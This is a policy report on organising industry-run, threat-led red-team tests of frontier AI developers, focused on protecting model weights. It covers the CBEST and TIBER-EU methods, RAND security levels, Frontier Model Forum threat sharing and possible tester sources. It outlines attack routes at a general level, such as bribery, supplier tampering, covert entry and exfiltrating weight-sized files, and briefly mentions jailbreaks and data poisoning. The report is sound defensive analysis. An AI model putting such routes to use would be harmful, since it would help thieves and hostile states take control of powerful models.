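# Industry-run security testing of frontier AI developers

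## What a threat-led test is and what its organiser must do

A threat-led test is an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems, based on intelligence about the organisation's actual adversaries. Financial supervisors adopted the method because ordinary security checks tend to look at one system at a time, so they don't show whether a patient attacker could work through a whole company using its staff, suppliers and procedures as well as its computers. British regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Union has a common framework, TIBER-EU, and a law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests since January 2025.

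In finance, a public authority oversees every threat-led test. Whether the AI industry could organise such tests itself depends on what that authority does and who else could do it. The companies tested would be frontier developers ("developers" for short), which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A test's organising body is whoever sets its rules, approves its scope and testers, oversees it and accepts the result.

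### Why model weights are worth stealing

The main target for a thief at a frontier developer is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that stealing the weights is far cheaper than training a leading model, which takes enormous computing power, large stores of data and a good deal of know-how. The reported computing cost was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. To run the stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer's monitoring and the restrictions that stop customers from misusing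 the model don't apply to the stolen copy.

Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets because they fill terabytes and few people need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. Targeting them also helps the tester, because the attack has a definite goal and the attackers either reach the point of copying the weights out or do not.

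The attackers who matter most are states. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they put into a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats RAND's definition of the top class, in which about 1,000 specialists work for years on one target with up to $1 billion. They have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Only the most capable states mount such operations, and they mount only a handful. An operation in the next class down takes around 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of these a year.

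RAND counted 38 routes to the weights, including unknown software flaws, stolen passwords, bugged equipment, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion and placing a spy as a job candidate. Strong defences against one route don't make up for weak defences against another. A developer with a well-patched network can still lose the weights if a forgotten server holds a second copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. A developer that plans its defences from published incidents will therefore underestimate the threat.

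### RAND's five security levels

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level (SL), the protection a system needs to withstand that class. Each higher level includes the measures of the levels below it and requires more demanding testing.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Security testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Internal reviews |
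| SL2 | Professionals seizing an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Compulsory outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Elite outside red team with access to design and code, tests of insiders and buildings |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies, repeated attempts to take the weights out |
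| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Active search for unknown flaws |

RAND offered its security levels (SLs) as benchmarks, not as a compliance regime, and its experts agreed less about the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A checklist will not settle this disagreement, but a realistic simulated attack can at least produce evidence. That evidence covers only the kinds of attackers that the red team, the group carrying out the attack, is able to imitate.

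Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the scale's levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added a second scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind a model. A developer might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2. Insights are harder to contain because someone can pass one on in a short conversation, and the experts in that study worried most about human sources. Their protection is probably also harder to test, because there is no single file for a red team to capture.

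In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful about centres that run finished models. It says proven technology is enough to make them very secure if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the wider goal of SL5, which suggests that it is still far off.

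### One test from start to finish

Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, four parties share the work of testing a firm such as a large British bank. The regulator (in practice the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority) leads. A control team of a few senior bank employees who know about the test manages it from day to day. The bank hires two outside suppliers, one for threat intelligence and one for the red team. The bank's own defenders also take part, but they aren't told about the test.

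The regulator opens the process with a letter, and the bank has 40 working days to respond. A bank may also volunteer, and a security incident may prompt the regulator to ask for a test. To set the scope, the regulator first names the important business services, those whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The control team then proposes the key systems that support each service and explains its choices, and the two sides agree what the attackers should try to do to those systems: read confidential data, alter records or interrupt the service. For a developer, the equivalent list might start from the five settings where RAND says model weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and copies run on a customer's premises.

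The bank may hire only suppliers that the Bank of England has accredited, and those suppliers must employ people who have passed examinations set by CREST, a membership body for security firms. The contracts must give the testers permission to attack, because attacking without it could be a computer crime.

The threat-intelligence firm then spends some weeks studying the bank as an attacker would, mostly from a distance to avoid alerting anyone. It writes one report on the target, covering leaked documents, exposed servers and useful facts about staff. A second report covers the adversaries: who is likely to attack this bank, why and how. The attack scenarios are based on both reports. They are fictional but draw on real cases, and they focus on probable attacks rather than every possible one. The suppliers must always consider a malicious insider and a compromised supplier. The regulator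 comments on the reports and the draft attack plan at a three-hour workshop, and the firm must address those comments before the reports become final. The regulators use the term "golden thread" for the link from the important service through the threat to each step of the attack.

The red team then carries out the attack, on live systems unless law or ethics forbid using them. The defenders are not told about the test. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for the same kind of test, explains that a test of detection and response is of little use if the defenders know it is coming. Where the law allows, the attackers may send deceptive emails, make false telephone calls or enter the premises in disguise. The red team usually reports every week to the control team and the regulator. The control team can halt the test if it endangers a service.

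Real attackers have more time than the red team and fewer scruples. So when the red team is stuck, the control team can give it a "leg up", such as an ordinary employee's account, to let it test the defences further in. The regulator must agree to the help, and the final report must record it. Some attacks remain off limits. CBEST can leave out physical attacks, and where an attack would be destructive, the red team must stop once it is in a position to do the damage. These limits would matter more in a test of an AI developer than in a test of a bank, because several of the attack routes on RAND's list are physical or involve putting pressure on people.

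Afterwards the red team shows how far it got in each scenario and says what it thinks it could have done with more time. It also interviews the defenders and scores their performance. TIBER-EU adds a replay, in which attackers and defenders go through the attack together so that the defenders can see which traces they missed and both sides can try variations. Neither scheme has a pass or fail result.

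The control team drafts a repair plan. The regulator comments, the parties agree on revisions, and supervisors follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer, until the bank confirms that it has closed each item. DORA adds an attestation, the authority's written confirmation that the test met the legal requirements, so that authorities elsewhere in the EU can recognise the test. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. The British division of tasks includes no equivalent and relies on continuing supervision.

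The British and European arrangements also differ in their legal footing. According to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025), DORA requires selected firms to undergo a test at least every three years, and the ECB is the responsible authority for the most significant banks. TIBER-EU provides the method for these tests, but the ECB (2025) reminds the banks it supervises that only DORA and its technical standards are binding, and that these take precedence over the framework.

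### The jobs an organising body must fill

The authority does none of the attacking and little of the research, and it does not pay the testers. An industry scheme could buy most of that work from the same kinds of supplier. It would still need someone to do the authority's own jobs, which are fewer but more awkward.

A threat-led test requires knowledge of who is targeting the developers and how those attackers work. In CBEST, a commercial firm gathers most of this intelligence, with some help from the state. The regulator checks that the bank has registered with a warning service run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency. The service passes on some threat feeds that are available nowhere else. Developers who worry about the top class of attacker need such help more than banks do, because little of those attackers' activity ever becomes public.

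Someone has to decide which testers are fit to carry out the attack. A company that hires its own testers has an incentive to choose lenient ones, and accreditation limits that choice. Accreditation also protects the company, since the red team will learn how to break into it.

Someone must safeguard the findings, because a finished report shows how to attack the bank. The control team gives the bank a code name and removes staff names, network addresses and configuration details before a report goes to the regulator. To prevent too much secrecy, the regulator's standard contract clauses entitle it to see drafts as well as final reports and forbid unnecessary redaction. The regulator later combines anonymised findings in a periodic report so that banks outside the programme can learn from them.

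A company that chooses its own test date can pick one that makes its security look better, such as after a big security upgrade or before a new data centre opens. British regulators themselves choose which firms are tested, and they can ask for a test after an incident.

The organiser's fifth job is to judge the test independently, which is harder because there is no pass mark. It must decide whether the scope covered what matters, whether the red team made a real effort and whether the repair plan is good enough. The Bank of England says a firm might cheat by keeping weak systems out of scope, warning the defenders, altering the final report or pressing the testers for a better result. Testers who suspect any of this must tell the regulator. That means reporting the client who pays them, and they will do it only if the body they report to is likely to support them.

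Finally, the organiser needs the power to make an unwilling company undergo a test and carry out repairs, even when those repairs cost money or slow down research. A British bank answers to its supervisor for its repair plan, as it does for any other supervisory matter. In the EU, testing is a legal duty. An industry body would need some other way to press companies to comply.

The ECB describes TIBER-EU as suitable for organisations of any type or size in any sector, including telecommunications and utility companies. But it wrote the framework for public authorities to adopt, and designed the whole testing sequence on the assumption that an authority would be present.

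### Testing a model and testing its developer

The US government already tests frontier models, but testing a model is different from testing its developer's security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

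Part of the confusion comes from the word "security". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) said the models' "security" would be evaluated before release, in classified environments. The official announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, more precisely describes the evaluations as assessing the capabilities of frontier AI. The developer gives the evaluators access to a model, and they test what it can do, such as whether it can discover and exploit flaws in software. They don't try to bribe an engineer or copy the weights off a server, so finding that a model is harmless or dangerous doesn't show how well its developer guards it.

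Capability tests and threat-led tests are related. A dangerous capability is a reason to protect the weights better. A few of the routes to theft that RAND lists also go through the model itself, such as extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. A red team testing a developer's security should try those routes too. Capability tests do not cover the other routes, which make up most of the list.

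The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit founded in 2023, is the obvious place to look for an organiser of tests of the second kind, those run on the developers themselves and across several companies. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among them. The FMF's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. The member firms fund the FMF through fees, and their representatives sit on its supervising board. The members have also signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses.

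No body appears to organise threat-led tests across frontier developers at present. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* up to July 2026 are issue briefs, technical reports, research updates and comments to government agencies. They include guidance on basic security practices and third-party assessments, but no security test of a member. Meserole told the subcommittee that penetration testing and red-teaming play important roles in securing AI systems, but this was advice to each company about its own defences. CAISI's agreements concern models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI in September 2026. Individual companies may well hire their own red teams, and some may have private arrangements with each other or with a government, but there is no sign of a common scheme with shared rules and an outside judge.

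### Three ways for an industry to check itself

If a red team gains access to a developer's model weights and the developer refuses to fix the weakness, the possible sanctions depend on the kind of scheme. Under self-regulation, an industry body writes the rules and checks compliance with no public authority above it, so its last resort is to expel the developer or publish the refusal. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is also a private body, but its rules bind the industry and a government agency oversees it. The SRO can penalise the developer, and the agency can overrule the SRO if it is too lenient. In peer review, staff from other developers assess the company's security. Peer review can operate within either arrangement and has no sanctions of its own.

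*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four models for the frontier AI sector. It rated government-enforced standards high for both the security achieved and likely compliance. It rated certification by an industry consortium medium-low on both, and voluntary collaboration between companies and government, with no compliance regime, low. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The study's reasoning is that a voluntary body will lose members if it demands too much, although companies that help write the rules may follow them with more conviction, and their engineers know what will work.

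The proposed checks also differ. The government-enforced model includes independent penetration testing by government, and the voluntary model would widen developers' access to such tests. Industry certification would rely on self-assessment, regular scans for known weaknesses and a periodic audit by an outside firm. An industry-run threat-led test would therefore require more of developers than the consortium that Mitch and colleagues sketched, but developers would have the same weak incentives to join.

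## Where the threat information would come from

A red team imitates the attackers described in its threat report, so a mistake in the report affects the whole test. If the report names a criminal gang as the developer's most likely attacker when the real danger is a foreign intelligence service, the developer may pass the test without learning whether it could stop the intelligence service. The developer also has a reason to prefer a report that names the gang, because a gang is easier to defend against.

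### What a threat report must contain

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) sets out what financial authorities expect from the intelligence firm. The firm lists the groups that might attack the company and ranks them by intent and capability. For each group, the firm must explain, with evidence, why the group would target this company, which systems it would aim for and how it usually works. The firm also looks at which parts of the company's network these groups have attacked before and which suppliers have already been breached. It must explain why it left other attackers out, which makes it harder to quietly omit an inconvenient one.

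The ECB illustrates this with an invented state-backed group. The group has targeted European countries for years and recently put a neighbouring country's payment processor out of action for two weeks. Its government has now ordered it to look for a way into European payment institutions, in case tensions rise further. A commercial firm could piece together most of that story from news reports and its own investigations, but only a government with spies or intercepted messages is likely to know about the order.

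The intelligence firm then matches each attacker and goal to specific techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real intruders operate. It usually drafts at least six rough scenarios, and the control team picks at least three to work out in full. Together, these must cover interruption, alteration and theft. For a developer, that might mean shutting down the public service, tampering with a model during training and copying the weights. A scheme focused on the weights would probably include several theft scenarios, each by a different route.

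Only one of the chosen scenarios may be speculative, meaning that the firm foresees the attack but cannot yet tie it to a known group. Developers would find this limit hard to meet because states' most serious operations rarely become public, so an honest author might have to invent most of the scenarios. A test against invented attackers may still find weaknesses, but it is not really threat-led.

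The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) lets a bank use its own staff as testers in some tests, but the provider that writes the intelligence report must always come from outside the bank. Gathering the intelligence typically takes about four weeks. The Bank of England allows about ten weeks for the whole intelligence phase, which includes writing the scenarios and a draft attack plan. In its tests, the intelligence firms keep supplying information during the attack.

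Some of the work needs doing only once for a whole sector. The *ART Threat Intelligence Guide* from the Dutch central bank (DNB) describes a "generic threat landscape" for Dutch finance. This landscape contains a geopolitical overview, the most relevant advanced attackers, the important functions within financial firms, and sample scenarios that whoever writes a bank's own report may borrow from but must adapt. An industry body could write the same kind of document for frontier developers. It is probably better suited to this than to any other part of the work, since a handful of developers presumably face many of the same attackers and each has seen only some of what those attackers do.

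### What developers already tell each other

The nearest thing to a shared pool of threat information is the agreement that the FMF's members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out the three kinds of information it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from);
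- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who might be behind them, their routes in and the technical traces they leave;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

In May 2026, only the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies were taking part. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this as a first step. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

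Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. Several would suit the preparation of a threat-led test, such as building profiles of attackers and looking for security gaps in a member's own systems. The published list does not include giving the material to an outside intelligence firm or using it to attack another member's systems. The companies might therefore have to amend the agreement before a common testing scheme could use the material.

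It is hard to tell how much information members share through the channel. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures and no example of a tip from one member helping another stop an intruder. The FMF had also used the shared material to produce guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

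In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and it is adversarial when it breaks the terms of service of the stronger model's developer. Each developer sees only its own customers' traffic, so sharing information could reveal that the same people are querying several companies' models.

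Most of this information concerns misuse of models rather than theft of their weights. Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities matter mainly because someone might misuse a model that its developer still controls. Only the threats category clearly covers break-ins, and it also includes attempts to manipulate a model through ordinary access. The "security vulnerabilities" in the progress update could include weaknesses in the computers that store the weights, but the FMF's published examples are all ways to bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt the model.

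Distillation falls somewhere between misuse and theft. The copier uses the same service as paying customers and ends up with an imitation of the model rather than its weights. A threat report could still use findings about distillation, since they show which companies want a developer's technology badly enough to break the rules for it. But they reveal little about how a state would bribe an engineer or tamper with a server on its way to a data centre.

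The FMF deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that a vague mandate gives members too much irrelevant material, while a defined one brings together the technical teams who can act on the information. That is reasonable for improving safeguards, but testing a developer's defences requires information about a wider range of incidents, including those whose only connection to AI is that the victim develops it.

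### The AI-ISAC and its alternatives

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange information about threats and weaknesses. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office to create an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector of infrastructure.

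In February 2026 the centre still existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said officials were weighing several options. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Andersen knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. The centre seems not to have launched by early December.

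The government has since turned its attention to a new task force, which President Trump announced in October to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). This is a poor sign for the planned AI-ISAC, which CISA's parent department was meant to lead.

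Even if the centre opens, it may not help much with the theft of weights. Its stated purpose is to spread information about AI-security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to deal with problems like sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. In most of these cases AI is the attacker's tool, or a product that a hospital or power company has installed, whereas someone stealing weights would target the developer's own staff and server rooms.

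The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, opposes creating a new one for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers combine, so analysts should look at all the methods together. It notes that phishing and custom malware have no centres of their own. It also argues that trusted procedures already exist for passing sensitive government intelligence to ISACs, so nothing prevents officials from sharing what they know about AI threats today.

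A new body would compete with the IT-ISAC, which treats AI as something attackers use rather than something they steal. A few developers with an unusually valuable asset may well need their own forum, but they could set it up inside an existing ISAC, as the IT-ISAC has already done with its forum for AI-related threats in general. This would be quicker than founding a new body and would give them the ISAC's existing channels to government.

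Two other government channels deal mainly with incidents and vulnerabilities. CISA's playbook (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily share information about both in AI systems, and what the agency will do with it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a clearinghouse for vulnerability information (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). A clearinghouse could help a red team choose which weaknesses to try, but it would not identify who wants a developer's weights or how far they would go to get them.

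### What an established centre does

The electricity industry's centre, E-ISAC, dates from 1999 and gives a fair idea of what a mature centre offers. Its staff answer a phone line day and night. Members can submit reports anonymously or by name, and they can take a feed that loads technical signs of an attack straight into their security software. In its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), E-ISAC asks members to report strangers photographing a site, unexplained drones, impostors trying to gain access and incidents involving insiders. It also asks them to report early, even when they know little.

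A threat report on a developer would need much the same evidence, because RAND identifies many routes to the model weights that involve people and buildings. The FMF's published examples include no such evidence, although its category of threats may be broad enough to cover it.

FS-ISAC, the equivalent in finance, also circulates alerts and runs exercises. The best-known exercise is E-ISAC's GridEx, held every two years. The eighth ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a discussion exercise for executives the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, up 48 percent on 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They worked through a fictional emergency at the same time and tested their own response and recovery plans. The lessons came out in March 2026, the association reported.

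Everyone knows the date of this kind of exercise in advance, and no real break-in takes place. The organisers tell the players what the attackers have done, so the exercise cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the attack. It shows how people respond once they know, including whether they call the right people and whether different companies' plans conflict. A covert attack on a live network tests detection, but usually at one company at a time.

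Developers could usefully rehearse their response to the theft of a model, because after a real theft they would have to decide quickly whom to warn and what to disconnect. Even a company that handles the rehearsal perfectly might fail to notice a real thief for months.

In finance, FS-ISAC runs exercises and public authorities separately oversee the covert tests. So even a sector with a mature ISAC and long experience of threat-led testing does not provide a model for combining the two.

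### Can the same body share and examine?

One argument for keeping them apart is that people stop talking to an organisation that can get them into trouble. E-ISAC has faced this problem for years because it is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces grid standards under a federal regulator. NERC forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations and forbids its compliance staff to ask them for it. The two groups work on separate networks. A security consultant told Utility Dive that NERC also built a physical wall through its Washington office to divide them.

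In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, which carries on the work of a former congressional commission, found that utilities' lawyers sometimes advised them to withhold information from E-ISAC despite the wall between it and NERC's enforcement staff. The lawyers were worried about liability, possibly including enforcement action. The group saw no obvious solution, because E-ISAC would probably lose funding and relationships it relies on if it left NERC. NERC answered that its safeguards had worked "without fail".

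Both accounts may be true, since a barrier can work perfectly and still not reassure the people who would suffer if it failed. The damage may also be modest, because the advice was only occasional and the commission ranked energy among the strongest sectors for cooperation between government and industry.

The FMF has the same worry about its own channel. In its issue brief, it warns that information sharing loses value quickly once participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage, and that companies will hold back if joining a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties. Two days after publishing the brief, it told a US government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. If the FMF also organised threat-led tests, a member might hesitate to tell it about a near miss, because the people planning that member's next test would then know where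 to look for weaknesses.

There is still a case for combining the two jobs, because testers who know what has happened at other companies will write better scenarios. E-ISAC already examines members in a small way through a service called VISOR. Its analysts search public sources for members' exposed systems and outdated software, then send each affected member a report with advice. This is unlikely to discourage members from being candid, because they get help and E-ISAC conducts no compliance reviews.

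The conflict therefore depends largely on the consequences of a test. A threat-led test would cause little friction if only the tested developer could read the result, but members would have reason to guard what they say if a bad result could lead to expulsion or publicity. Yet those consequences would also give outsiders a reason to trust the scheme.

A partial separation looks feasible. Where authorities have enough staff, the EU's rules strongly encourage them to keep the people managing a bank's test from supervising that bank during the test. An industry body could likewise employ different people for sharing information and for testing. But it could not copy NERC's wall exactly, because that wall stops information passing from the sharing staff to the examiners, who need some of it in a threat-led scheme.

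The sharing staff could remove company names and pass on only a summary of threats across the sector. With six members, though, a knowledgeable reader may be able to guess where an anonymous incident happened.

### What only governments know

Even if developers pool their knowledge, they will know least about the most dangerous attackers. A company knows about the intrusions it detects, and a commercial intelligence firm knows about those at its clients as well. Governments can also draw on intercepted messages, agents inside foreign intelligence services and evidence from victims who never went public. They may know which service has orders to steal a model, or which methods it saves for such targets. They guard this knowledge closely because an adversary that learns its information has leaked can change its methods and may find the source.

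The electricity industry gets help from government through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, run by E-ISAC and the US Department of Energy. The programme places sensors on the networks of energy companies that pay to join. Analysts search the data for signs of particular attackers, exchange information with the department and advise the company, which still owns its data. In principle, a programme like this lets officials compare companies' traffic with secret indicators without giving the companies those indicators.

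A developer might well refuse to have a government-linked sensor on a network that carries its customers' conversations. Sensors are also better for detecting attacks than for predicting what an attacker will do next, so they would be only indirectly useful for writing a threat report.

A more direct route is for a government to give security clearances to a few people at the developer, the organising body or the intelligence firm and brief them in secret. Those people then have to design an attack based on what they heard, but others will have to carry it out and fix the weaknesses it exposes. If the scenario stays classified, the engineers making the fixes may not be allowed to read about it.

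A similar difficulty has already arisen in testing models. The June executive order provides for a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold. Hickok, a critic of the order, warns that even a model's developers may be denied information if they lack clearances.

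A lighter arrangement might be enough for most tests. The intelligence firm would write its scenarios from public and commercial sources. A cleared official would then read the draft and point out what looked unrealistic or missing, without giving reasons. British regulators already comment on draft threat reports, so this step would fit the existing process. This review would reveal far less than a briefing, although the developer would have to trust the official's advice.

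Someone in government would have to agree to share threat information regularly, and it isn't settled who in the US government is responsible for this. The NSA's role under the executive order concerns what models can do, not who is trying to steal them. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), but those reports would go to the government, not to developers. Companies also have legal worries. The 2015 law on sharing cyber information was close to expiry, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Homeland Security's new industry council lacks its predecessor's liability protections.

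A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. This would give developers a clearer point of contact in government and access to a range of federal services and tools. Without some such link, industry testers could probably imitate criminals and many insiders well enough, because those attackers' methods are better known. To imitate a leading intelligence service, they would depend heavily on what they remembered from working for one.

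## Who would carry out the attacks

An accurate threat report on an intelligence service's methods is of little use to a red team that lacks the skills to copy them. In RAND's second-highest class of attacker, about 100 people work on one target for a year. Commercial tests are far smaller. In its *Red Team* guidelines (2024) for simulated attacks on financial firms, the Association of Banks in Singapore expects a complex exercise at a large institution to take four to six months, including scenario planning.

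### What imitating a state would take

The most familiar part of the work is breaking into computers. Developers train and run their models on clusters (large groups of linked servers), which they often rent from cloud companies. An intruder might steal an engineer's login, use it to gain wider permissions and then reach the storage that holds the weights. Good commercial red teams use much the same methods when they test banks, though fewer of them will know the software that runs a training cluster.

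Testers need permission from the owner of every system they attack. The Association of Banks in Singapore warns that some cloud companies forbid simulated attacks or require advance notice. A developer's permission doesn't entitle testers to attack the cloud company's staff or control software, even though the safety of the weights may depend on both. An industry body might negotiate permission from cloud companies more easily than a single developer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are leading cloud companies and also members of the FMF.

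Attacks on live systems can also do expensive damage, for example by interrupting a training run. The guidelines let a firm declare its riskiest systems "no-fly zones". Alternatively, the team can break into the live system and carry out the harmful step on a replica, using the same level of access. The guidelines also suggest taking out only representative data. At a developer, that could mean copying out a dummy file as large as the weights. This would show whether anyone notices terabytes leaving the network, without creating another copy of the model for someone to steal.

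Testers also have to know where the weights are. A developer may keep versions saved during training, copies on the servers that handle customer requests and perhaps others on a partner's premises, each with its own protections and its own set of people with access. Outside testers could spend months working this out, whereas a state could hire or bribe a former employee. Giving the red team design documents at the start is therefore realistic as well as cheaper. RAND already assumes at SL3 that testers can see the design and the code.

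Recruiting insiders is much harder to imitate. An intelligence officer may befriend an engineer for a year, offer money or threaten relatives abroad. Testers can't threaten anyone, and a fake bribe could ruin an innocent person's career. As a substitute, the Association of Banks in Singapore describes a "trusted agent", an employee who agrees in advance to help the testers, for instance by opening an infected file. This kind of exercise can show how far a disloyal engineer would get before anyone noticed, but not how many engineers would take a bribe or how many would report the offer.

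Attacks through suppliers are also hard to imitate fully. A state can intercept a server on its way to a data centre and alter it, or break into a software company whose updates the developer installs. A red team has no right to attack the supplier, which has other customers to protect. With the control team's help, it can deliver an altered server or a tampered update and see whether the developer's checks catch it. This doesn't test the supplier's defences, or whether the checks would catch the most advanced hardware implants, which few private firms could build.

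Physical entry is easier to arrange. Testers who get into the developer's offices can leave a device plugged into the network. They carry a letter in which a senior executive tells guards how to verify their story. If another company owns the data centre, that company must also consent. Armed guards may make a covert entry too dangerous. Hidden microphones are probably off limits in many places, because an employer usually can't authorise someone to record its employees' private conversations.

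States also hoard software flaws that nobody else knows about. A commercial team may find one during a test but can't count on it, so the control team can give the testers the access that such a flaw would have provided. This kind of help, which British testers call a leg up, makes it possible to test most of the inner defences. If the defences hold, the test shows only that they held from that starting point, and a state might still get past them.

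### Three possible sources of attackers

An industry scheme could hire accredited commercial firms, employ its own standing team or ask a government to supply one.

| | Commercial firm | Standing team | Government team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong on networks and deceiving staff; often new to training clusters | Learns developers' systems over repeated tests | Probably strongest on espionage, hardware and unknown flaws |
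| Pay | Market fees for each test | Permanent salaries that must compete with developers' offers | Public pay scales, which make specialists hard to keep |
| Clearances | Some staff may hold them from other work | Needs a government sponsor | Already in place |
| Conflicts of interest | Wants the client's next contract | Depends on developers' fees | May have its own uses for what it finds |
| Access to sensitive systems | Negotiated with each developer | One agreement could cover every member | Developers are likely to resist |

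Commercial firms are the easiest testers to start with because they already have contracts, insurance and methods ready. However, the Association of Banks in Singapore ranks outside suppliers among the greatest dangers of a simulated attack, since a rogue tester could steal information or leave a backdoor, and an incompetent one could break something important. At an AI developer, a rogue tester might steal the model.

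A standing team would get to know the developers it tests. The guidelines note that a tester who returns to the same firm builds up knowledge much as a persistent attacker would, although a new tester brings different ideas. But the organising body might not have enough work to keep specialists in hardware, buildings and deception fully occupied, because there are only a handful of developers to test. The team would also know how to break into every member firm, which would make its staff valuable targets for foreign recruiters.

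Government teams would come closest to the real attacker, but they would have difficulty getting access. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how the June executive order told an NSA-led group to design a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Even that access is voluntary, and it is much less intrusive than letting officials move freely through the company's network. A developer with foreign customers would have to explain why it had let an intelligence agency in. The agency would also have a conflict of interest, because a flaw in widely used software might be more useful to its own spies if nobody fixed it.

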